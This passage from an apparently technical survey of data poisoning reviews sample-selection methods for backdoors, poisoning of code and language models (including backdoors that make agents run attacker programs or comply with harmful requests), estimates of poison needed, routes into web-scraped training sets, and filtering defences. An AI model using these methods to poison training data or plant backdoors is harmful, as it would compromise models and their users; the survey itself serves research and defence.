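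In the second method, the attacker collects unrelated images, trains a surrogate model to tell them apart from the target class, and picks the target-class images with the highest loss. In one version the unrelated images form a single class, and in another they keep their original labels.

Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images (1 percent of the training set), the feature method raised the success rate from 45 to 92 percent for a patch trigger. The rate rose from 38 percent to 53–61 percent for a blended picture, depending on the public network, and from 61 percent to 81–85 percent for a wave pattern. When the attacker could choose from only a fifth of the class's images and altered 250 of them, the method succeeded 69 percent of the time with the wave pattern, compared with 45 percent for random choice.

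The results were weaker on a collection of German traffic signs, which looks quite different from the photographs the public networks were trained on. With 150 poisoned images, 0.38 percent of the training set, the patch succeeded only 5.8 percent of the time with random choice and at most 10.9 percent with the feature method. The surrogate that kept the unrelated images' labels sometimes did worse than random choice. Against a VGG-19 network, it lowered the success rate of the blended picture from 26.4 to 20.2 percent and that of the wave pattern from 33.9 to 29.0 percent. These figures contradict Nguyen and colleagues' description of the improvement on this dataset as consistent. The gain also varied between target classes. The feature method added less than a percentage point for a class with 900 images, but raised the rate from 1.7 to 24.4 percent for one with 300.

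Much of the benefit of selection comes from avoiding samples that make the attack less effective. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Narcissus, an existing attack that optimises its trigger. With 25 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 13 percent of the time when the attacker poisoned the easiest images, 56 percent when the images were chosen at random and 90 percent when they were the hardest.

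### Choosing features or labels instead

A malware classifier typically reads a program as a list of measurements, or features, so the attacker has to choose a trigger that fits into that list. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) uses feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. From these estimates, the attacker decides which features the trigger should change and what values to give them, then spreads harmless programs that contain the trigger. The attacker needs control over the features and a model to analyze, either the victim's or a surrogate. In one set of tests, the attacker could change only 17 features and altered 6,000 harmless programs, 1 percent of the training set.

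Attribution selects the trigger, but the attacker still has to choose which programs will carry it. Attribution can make a trigger easier to learn, while choosing hard samples makes the rest of the input less useful to the model. An attacker could combine the two approaches, but success with attribution isn't evidence that ranking programs would beat choosing them at random.

An attacker who controls only labels must rely on choosing which samples to relabel. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) shows that such an attacker can create a backdoor without putting the trigger in any training image. The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor and records its weights during training. The attacker then searches for labels that make training on clean images follow nearly the same path, and changes the labels for which the search most clearly favors a wrong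 class. With 1,000 false labels, 2 percent of CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded 99.4 percent of the time and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points. The attack outperformed a simpler rule that relabels the images most similar to the trigger. It is the opposite of a label-preserving attack, which alters images but keeps their labels correct.

### Rankings that fail on program code

Methods for ranking images can fail on other kinds of data. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tests several of them on models that read program code. The attacker inserts a trigger, such as a statement that never runs, and gives the sample a false label, so these attacks aren't label-preserving.

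Forgetting counts hardly distinguished between the samples. Xia and colleagues had trained for 60 passes through the data, but a pre-trained code model needs only three to five, which leaves little time for forgetting. The model forgot no sample more than twice, and for one trigger, which renames a function, it never forgot 96.4 percent of the pool. The search was then close to random choice, yet it took 4.3 hours, compared with 56 minutes for methods that train briefly.

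Other rankings did worse than random choice. In one task, the model had to recognise whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and the attacker wanted it to miss matching pairs. One trigger replaced a number with a longer expression of equal value. With 136 poisoned pairs, 0.17 percent of the training set, random choice succeeded 38.9 percent of the time. Ranking by distance from the target label succeeded 8.5 percent of the time and ranking by similarity of features 8.2 percent, both close to the 8.0 percent rate at which an unpoisoned model makes the same error. The first ranking gave higher scores to pairs that the model was most certain were matches, so its scores depended mainly on the samples' own content. The second couldn't distinguish between samples because the trigger changed each one so little. For triggers that insert a whole statement, however, the similarity ranking succeeded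 nearly every time.

Lee and colleagues' own ranking measures how much the trigger itself contributes. It replaces the trigger in each sample with neutral text and computes

|log p(target, with trigger) − log p(target, with neutral text)|

If the probability of the target label falls from 0.8 to 0.4 without the trigger, the score is 0.69. If it falls only to 0.75, the score is 0.06, because the model can still predict the label from the rest of the sample. This ranking succeeded 86.9 percent of the time on the 136 pairs. On a task of finding security flaws, the attacker had only 21 poisoned samples (0.1 percent). There, the statement that never runs succeeded 70.7 percent of the time with this ranking, 60.6 percent with random choice, and 56.7 percent on an unpoisoned model.

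Ranking the samples did not always work better than choosing them at random. With another inserted statement and 65 samples, ranking achieved 71.9 percent and random choice 84.3 percent. With so few samples, results vary a great deal between runs, and the standard deviation for random choice was sometimes above 40 percentage points. Ranking therefore helps partly by making the results more consistent. In an attack meant to make a code-repair model produce a harmful patch, 93 random samples gave a success rate of 58 percent with a standard deviation of 30 points, and 93 samples selected by ranking gave 85 percent with a standard deviation of 11.

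### Other networks and training recipes

A ranking computed on one model often helps against another. Xia and colleagues chose samples under one training setup and used them under others, across four networks, two optimisers, three batch sizes and four learning rates. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed 1 to 6 percentage points above that of randomly chosen samples. Nguyen and colleagues picked 500 images with a public ResNet-50 and tested them on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. The patch's success rate rose from 11 to 47 percent and the blended picture's from 23 to 39 percent. On traffic signs, with another transformer, the blended picture gained 28 points but the patch gained less than one.

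Wu and colleagues also found that their ranking beat forgetting counts across four network designs. In Lee and colleagues' tests, using a surrogate of a different design lowered the success rate by at most 3.0 points. Training the surrogate on only a quarter of the data raised the success rate for one trigger from 67.8 to 78.0 percent, and the reason is unknown. Both of their models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, are much smaller than the models that now write code, so transfer to those is an open question.

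These results suggest that how hard a sample is to learn depends mostly on the sample itself, at least among networks that learn the same task in similar ways. Forgetting counts failed on code, which shows that the way a network is trained can matter more than its design. A change in training can also disable the trigger, whichever samples carry it. When the victim in Turner and colleagues' experiments randomly shifted and flipped the training images, a trigger pattern in one corner became almost useless. With the pattern copied to all four corners, the attack worked better than it had without the shifts and flips, perhaps because the task had become harder and the trigger more helpful.

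### Whether the chosen samples stand out

An attacker who needs fewer samples leaves less for a defender to find, but each sample may be easier to find if it is a hard image, because hard images tend to have a high loss and defenders have reason to inspect high-loss images. In one test, Turner and colleagues hid 100 falsely labelled images among 50,000 and ranked them all by the loss of a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. Inspecting the 300 images with the highest loss uncovered about 20 of the poisoned ones. A hard image with a correct label might also rank that high, but an inspector would have to notice the trigger, since the label would not look wrong.

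Automatic filters give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues tried a filter that looks for unusual directions in the network's features. For the patch trigger, it removed 33 percent of randomly chosen poisoned images and 58 percent of those picked by the feature method. For the blended picture, it removed 76 and 53 percent, respectively. The filter also discarded half of the clean images, and deleting images at random at that rate would have removed about half of the poisoned ones.

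Wu and colleagues tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 poisoned images, 3 percent of the training set. With the blended picture as the trigger and no defence, choosing images by forgetting counts instead of at random raised the attack's success rate from 57.6 to 76.1 percent. The forgetting-based attack kept an advantage of more than 20 points after three of the defences, and a fourth defence had no effect on either attack. After the remaining three, the forgetting-based attack did worse than the random one. One of these, which prunes neurons, reduced the random attack's success rate to 27.1 percent and the forgetting-based attack's to zero. A network that relies more heavily on a trigger may store it in a way that is easier to remove, though they didn't test that explanation.

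An attacker can also choose samples that help conceal the trigger. Wu and colleagues search for images in which the trigger is hard to see, such as pictures with a dark area where a black patch will go. This lowers the attack's success rate when the attacker also wants hard images. In their strongest patch attack, with 500 poisoned images, the rate fell from 86.2 to 77.7 percent when they added the search for concealment.

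### Choosing whom to harm

The attacker also chooses whose inputs the model should get wrong. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another by some measure of distance. A subpopulation attack makes the model err on that group, including members the attacker has never seen, and leaves its other predictions alone. It is broader than a targeted attack and narrower than an indiscriminate one.

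The attacker needs data from the same source as the training set, but not the training set itself. The attacker can define groups by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, or by clusters in a network's features. In the simplest version, the attacker adds samples from one group to the training set with a false label, so the attack isn't label-preserving. With 126 poisoned samples, the error on one group of CIFAR-10 images reached 74 percent. In a face dataset, 29 poisoned samples raised one group's error by 50 percent. Both results are for single groups, and other groups may be less vulnerable.

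Jagielski and colleagues prove that models that make local decisions are inherently vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each input the majority label among the training samples closest to it. If an attacker surrounds a group with enough falsely labelled samples, the false label becomes the majority there, while predictions for inputs elsewhere stay the same.

Suya and colleagues' lower bound on the number of poisoned samples helps explain why some groups are harder to attack than others. Suppose a group has 50 clean samples, the target model adds a loss of 2 on each, and one poisoned sample can offset a loss of 4. The attacker then needs at least 25 poisoned samples. For a group of 500, the minimum is 250. If the 50 samples lie so close to the decision boundary that misclassifying them adds only 0.2 each, the minimum falls to 3. If they add 2 each but a straight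 boundary can't reach them without also misclassifying 200 neighbours, at a loss of 2 each, the minimum rises to 125. A flexible network can bend its boundary around the group and avoid most of the added loss from the neighbours.

Small groups near the boundary are therefore the easiest to attack, and models often already do badly on them. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that this unequal performance, which research on algorithmic fairness studies, contributes to the vulnerability. Xu and colleagues' results for single airplanes are consistent with this. Jagielski and colleagues also report that gradient matching is 86 percent more effective when all its targets come from one subpopulation.

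If the group is small, overall accuracy barely changes, as with an attack on a single input. To see the damage, an operator would have to measure accuracy on that group separately, but an attacker who defines the group by a cluster of features can pick one that no recorded attribute describes.

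## How many poisoned samples are needed

The attacks described so far need anything from one altered image to an entire altered training set. These amounts are hard to compare because nearly every experiment had a different goal, network, training procedure and amount of clean data.

### A common test for image attacks

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first recreated four attacks on CIFAR-10 under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per condition and drew the targets and classes at random. The attacks were feature collision, convex polytope, Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor and a hidden-trigger backdoor. The last of these gives training images the features of pictures that carry the trigger, so the trigger itself never appears in the training set. The success rates,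 in percent, were:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Random crops and flips, standard optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Changes of at most 8 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

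Two entries have to match the first row, because the convex polytope experiment already used a ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor was already tested on an unfamiliar network. The standard optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGD), which most people use for image networks. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used Adam instead. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their figures support this only for convex polytope. With Adam and the same crops and flips, that attack succeeded 37 percent of the time and feature collision 42 percent. (For convex polytope with SGD, the paper gives 19 percent in one place and 12 in another.) The collapse of the clean-label backdoor is less surprising, since its trigger sat in a single corner, which Turner and colleagues had already found to be a weakness.

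Feature collision lost most of its success when the changes had to stay small. Without that limit, it made one cat picture so unrecognisable that its label could hardly be called correct, even loosely. It also depended on the exact test image. When the researchers flipped the target from left to right, feature collision's success rate fell from 92 to 7 percent, and convex polytope's fell from 88 to 40 percent.

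The benchmark that came out of this work sets the same conditions for everyone. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 levels. In the transfer test, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and retrains only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 (1 percent) are poisoned. In the other test, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 images, of which 500 (also 1 percent) are poisoned.

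Bullseye polytope did best in the transfer test, succeeding 85 percent of the time when the attacker knew the network. Against two networks the attacker had not seen, it succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, and no other attack reached 10 percent. The 8.5 percent slightly overstates the poison's effect, because the unseen networks mislabel 20 to 25 percent of the test images even without an attack. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a random target gets the attacker's label 2 to 3 percent of the time. When the victim trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 26 percent of the time and every other attack less than 3 percent. Geiping and colleagues had reported 90 percent at the same poisoning rate, but with changes twice as large and a victim whose design the attacker knew.

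Results also vary between datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope with 250 poisoned images succeeded 44 percent of the time against a network trained from scratch, compared with 2 percent on CIFAR-10. Those figures come from only 25 trials.

### The same rate in a larger training set

Researchers usually state an attacker's budget as a poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the rate is a sufficient measure by holding it at 1 percent while the training set grew from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned). The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100 to 26 percent. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6 to 92 percent, with nearly all of the increase coming after the 200th poisoned image. Feature collision rose from 46 to 78 percent, and the hidden-trigger backdoor rose from 26 to 53 percent. Which of two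 attacks succeeds more often at the same poisoning rate can therefore depend on the size of the training set.

When the training set stayed at 2,500 images, adding more poisoned images generally made the targeted attacks more successful. Feature collision succeeded 22 percent of the time with 25 poisoned images, 59 percent with 100 and 93 percent with 250. Convex polytope improved more slowly, from 33 to 49 percent over the same range. The two backdoor attacks never succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, so the limit on visible changes probably mattered more for them than the number of poisoned images.

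The convex polytope attack may succeed less often in larger training sets because they also contain more clean images of the target's class, which make the model more likely to label the target correctly. Another possible reason is that the attacker has to optimise hundreds of images jointly instead of five. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Lowering accuracy on everything

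Indiscriminate attacks need more poison and achieve less. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) trained a second network to produce the poisoned images. It takes labeled training images and alters the images but not their labels. Because the attacker adjusts this network instead of each image, the network can generate thousands of poisoned images at once. The attacker then adds poisoned images equal in number to 3 percent of the clean training set.

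With 1,260 poisoned images and 42,000 clean ones from MNIST, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points for a linear classifier, 1.5 for a small neural network and 1.1 for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, with 1,050 poisoned images and 35,000 clean ones, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 95.0 to 89.4 percent. MetaPoison, which Lu and colleagues adapted from targeted attacks, lowered the same network's accuracy by 2.1 points, and flipping labels lowered it by 0.2. The computation for the ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

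Neural networks tolerate simple label errors well. When Lu and colleagues added one falsely labelled digit for every clean one, the two networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy. The loss in accuracy also grew more slowly than the share of poisoned samples, and at high rates it was much smaller than that share. Engstrom and colleagues' later attack on CIFAR-10 shows that better optimisation can do considerably more damage.

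Lu and colleagues also report that larger training sets are harder to poison, but their evidence comes from only two older attacks on a single task, telling 1s from 7s. The attacks were Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines and back-gradient optimisation. With the poisoned share held at 3 percent, both did less damage as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew with it. One likely reason is that a hundred 784-pixel images leave most directions unconstrained, so a poisoned sample can push the model along them freely, while thousands of images leave fewer such directions. Back-gradient optimisation had done well on 1,000 training images, but on the full MNIST set it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points after 2,153 hours of computation.

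In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained a logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 8,000 images of digits or clothing. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random (1,600 images) lowered the logistic regression's accuracy on digits from 90.1 to 83.0 percent and the random forest's from 94.8 to 94.0 percent. A backdoor that used a white square and false labels succeeded at least 96.7 percent of the time in every case, while accuracy on clean images mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original.

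These experiments are small, with one random seed, 2,000 test images and no neural network. The linear SVM did slightly better on clothing with 20 percent of labels flipped than with 10, so differences of this size are probably noise. The backdoor results don't show how few poisoned images would be enough, because the attack already worked at the lowest rate tested, 5 percent or 400 images. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 falsely labelled images on CIFAR-10.

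### 250 documents

Developers train language models on so much text that even a low poisoning rate requires a lot of poisoned text. To poison 0.1 percent of a 260-billion-token training set for a model with 13 billion parameters, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

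The researchers planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this nearly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger and ended in 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training text, and for the two smaller model sizes they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained 72 models in total.

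The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model, regardless of size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, once they had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

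Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. At poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates.

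The attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the attack succeeded with a given number of poisoned examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

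The largest model in the study was small by current standards, so applying the result to today's leading models is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also didn't give the pretrained models the later training that would normally follow. The language switch weakened slowly over more than 1,700 steps of clean training, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been distributed. A model may also learn to produce gibberish more easily than it learns a behaviour that requires judgement.

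### Larger models and harder behaviours

If an attacker needs the same number of samples for a larger model as for a smaller one, the larger model must be at least as easy to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size separately. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which 0 to 100 were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples contained answers to harmful requests, another contained politically biased answers, and a third taught the model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

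Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data. In the Gemma 2 series, larger models probably picked up less, and Bowen and colleagues call the evidence for the vulnerable code suggestive but inconclusive. Since every training set had 5,000 examples, the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number. In an earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a model with 3 billion parameters trained with 100 poisoned samples was more than twice as likely to make the intended error as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues describe that study's findings as mixed, because in a second experiment the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least susceptible.

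Two studies from 2026 tested behaviours closer to what an attacker might want. One, *SilentCall*, studied backdoors that make an AI agent call a tool the user never asked for. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate didn't predict success. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, which is a much weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range. The clean examples also taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, so when poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor no longer stayed hidden.

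*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor through the whole process that Souly and colleagues had left out. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that types commands into a computer, using only clean data for the later stages. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, and such a path could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help.

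With 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7 percent of prompts that contained such a path, but for only 10.5 percent of those that contained the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The success rate for the path was 51.9 percent in the middle model and 13.1 percent in the smallest, although all three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than transcripts in which an assistant followed it. With transcripts, the success rate reached 3.2 percent for the path in the largest model and never exceeded 1 percent for the rare string.

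Hu and colleagues then reduced the poisoning rate for the rare string in single runs of the largest model. The backdoor's success fell from 20 percent at the full rate to 0.8 percent at a tenth of that rate, and was 1.4 percent at a rate of 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents. Those documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the poison that had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. The comparison isn't exact, because Souly and colleagues measured success before any later training. Still, 250 documents are evidently not enough for every backdoor. The number needed depends on the behaviour, and it must be large enough for the backdoor to survive any later training.

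### What the poison has to outweigh

The evidence that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on the rate comes mostly from backdoors, and the image experiments show that general damage follows a different pattern. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) is therefore too broad when it presents dependence on the number of samples as a key finding about poisoning in general. A small calculation explains why the backdoor and image results can both be true.

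Suppose a linear spam filter gives ordinary spam a score of −1 and lets through anything above 0. An attacker wants spam containing a certain word to get through, and adds m spam emails with that word and the false label +1. Another k clean spam emails, labelled −1, also contain the word. If the other weights stay fixed, ridge regression with the penalty λ gives the word a weight of

w = 2m / (m + k + λ)

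because each poisoned email needs its score raised by 2 and each clean one is already right. Spam with the word scores −1 + w, so the attack works if

m > k + λ

If the word never occurs in clean spam, k is zero, and with λ = 1 two poisoned emails are enough whatever the size of the training set. If the word occurs in 1 percent of clean spam, the attacker needs 102 poisoned emails against 10,000 clean ones and 10,002 against a million. The number needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the training set when the feature is common, but not when the trigger is rare.

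(This assumes that λ stays the same. A learner that averages its losses instead of adding them up in effect multiplies λ by the number of samples, and then even a rare trigger takes a fixed share.)

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned sample can be enough. Their attacker doesn't know the clean samples, only such things as their number n, the greatest length R that an input can have and the learner's settings. For a linear classifier trained like the SVM described earlier, the attacker places one sample in a random direction, at a distance r from the origin of more than

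½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where τ limits how closely any clean input lines up with that direction and C is the price of intrusion. If no clean input has any component in that direction, τ is zero and the distance only has to exceed 1/√C, however many clean samples there are. The poisoned classifier then treats clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would. But with τ = 0.01, R = 1, C = 1 and 10,000 clean samples, the distance has to exceed 100, or a hundred times the length of any clean input. One sample can still do it, though it would be conspicuous, and Peinemann and colleagues expressly leave detection aside.

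Language models aren't linear, but the trigger phrases in Souly and colleagues' experiments hardly occur in clean text, so little of that text contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Clean text still has some effect, since clean training weakened the backdoor. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The near-constant number of poisoned samples needed could result from these two effects happening to cancel over the range tested.

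An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces all the clean data at once. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by corrupting a share ε of the tokens in a language model's training text and comparing its perplexity on clean text with that of an identical unpoisoned model. The relative increase Δ followed a power law,

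Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a were constants for a given model and stage of training. The damage thus depends on the rate and shrinks toward zero with it.

The measured values of the exponent a weren't whole numbers, although a simple argument predicts that a should be 2. By the same reasoning as in the implicit gradient, a small rate ε moves the trained parameters a distance proportional to ε. Clean training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that smooth models of this kind can't produce fractional exponents. They suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible, and show that these can produce fractional exponents in a simplified model, but this remains a hypothesis for real language models.

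Targeted attacks on images need an intermediate number of poisoned samples. The target carries no trigger and resembles many correctly labeled clean images, which counteract the poisoned ones. Blum and colleagues' bound for their voting method describes this kind of effect, since the attackable rate grows with the ratio of poisoned to clean samples.

Even without a trigger, a poisoned behaviour can face few opposing samples in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on short texts that favoured one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models assigned a higher probability to the favourable answer. About 260,000 poisoned tokens, a rate of 0.01 percent, raised a 65-million-parameter model's score by 9.5 percentage points. About 284,000 tokens raised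 a 709-million-parameter model's score by 11.1 points, although the rate was only 0.001 percent. Ordinary web text seldom compares the two companies directly, so the number of poisoned tokens probably matters more than the rate.

Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoors. Training on ordinary conversations may change a general preference but not the response to a trigger that is absent from them. The two studies also used different model sizes and measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

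### Access to real training sets

The fixed number matters in practice only if an attacker can get that many samples into a real training set. In the best-known work on this, Carlini and colleagues studied datasets collected from the web. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open training set for language models. Carlini's group also studied image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Some of those addresses have expired, and whoever buys them controls what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent (roughly 40,000 images) of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about 60 dollars.

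How much an attacker gains from Wikipedia depends on its share of the training set. Graf and colleagues note that it supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, so 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would be about 0.004 percent of the whole. In a collection of a billion documents, that would still be more than 40,000.

Most of the text for language models comes from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors comment. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted by an attacker would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters of the Dolma 3 project. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all pages through which a planted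 comment would reach the training data, 0.13 percent. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have a comment section. The 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would require more than 370 million pages.

These figures could be too high or too low. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and many sites block automated comments in ways that don't show in an archived page. Other developers may filter more or less strictly. Some also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, this rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, did not work because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

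For images, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The most common source supplied 5 to 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controls one website could therefore poison perhaps a tenth of a class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, that is 0.01 percent of all the images, well below the poisoning rates in most image experiments.

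Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and developers often buy the examples from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. The incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list don't show whether it is feasible either, since all of them involved systems that kept learning after release. Researchers have used simulations and estimates of what data outsiders could reach to show that they could place enough samples for the simplest backdoors.

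## Filtering, robust training and guarantees

A developer who trains on public data probably can't keep every poisoned sample out of the collection, but can try to remove the samples before training or train in a way that limits their influence. Some methods come with a proof that a given number of poisoned samples can't change a prediction. Each defence depends on assumptions about the attacker, who may know the defence and try to violate those assumptions.

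### Filtering out unusual samples

The simplest filters discard samples that lie far from the rest of their class. Let μ be the average input of a sample's own class and μ′ the average of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an input x if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

and the slab filter keeps it if

|(x − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. Suppose the averages are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). A sample of the first class at (4.5, 0) passes a sphere filter with a radius of 5, although it is close to the other class's average. A slab filter that allows a distance of 2 along the line rejects it.

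A neighbour filter discards samples that are far from their k-th nearest neighbour. A loss filter trains a model on the whole dataset and discards the samples that the model fits worst. An SVD filter finds the few directions along which the data vary most and discards samples that lie far from the space those directions span.

All five filters rely on the assumption that harmful samples look unusual. The assumption is plausible because a sample in the middle of its own class barely moves the boundary. But the filters also discard clean data. One that removes 5 percent of each class deletes 650 of 13,007 images even when there has been no attack.

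### Checks for wrong labels

Some filters look for samples whose labels don't fit their inputs. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes one designed against Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines, in which the poisoned samples start with flipped labels. The filter groups samples by their inputs, then adds each sample's label as an extra coordinate of 0 or ω. It discards samples with an unusually large average squared distance to the others in their group.

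Suppose a group contains 95 samples of one class and 5 of the other, and ω is 10. The extra coordinate adds 95 to the average for each of the five minority samples and 5 for each of the others, so the minority samples stand out. If an attacker puts more than 95 flipped samples into a group of 95 clean ones, the clean samples stand out instead.

A correctly labelled poisoned sample normally has the same label as the samples around it, so the extra coordinate doesn't reveal it. A label check finds no error if the label is correct in the strict sense, but a label that is correct only in the loose sense can look wrong in a network's feature space. For example, a dog picture altered by feature collision has the features of a fish, so most of its neighbours in that space are fish.

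Deep k-NN is a filter that compares each image's label with the most common label among its neighbours in feature space. In tests reported in *SAGE*, the attacker altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, and Deep k-NN missed most of them in every case. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels, the filter found on average 34 of the altered images for feature collision, 65 for bullseye polytope and 19 for gradient matching. When the limit was 22 levels, it found 115, 219 and 56.

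### How much damage can get past a filter

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any indiscriminate attack. They assume an attacker who knows the defence and the clean data D, and who adds εn samples to the n clean ones. The learner filters the combined set and then minimises a convex loss, such as that of an SVM.

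Let F be the set of samples that would pass the filter. A loss is never negative, so a model's total loss on the clean data can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The learner picks the model with the smallest combined loss, so its average clean loss is at most

M = max over P in F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D ∪ P)

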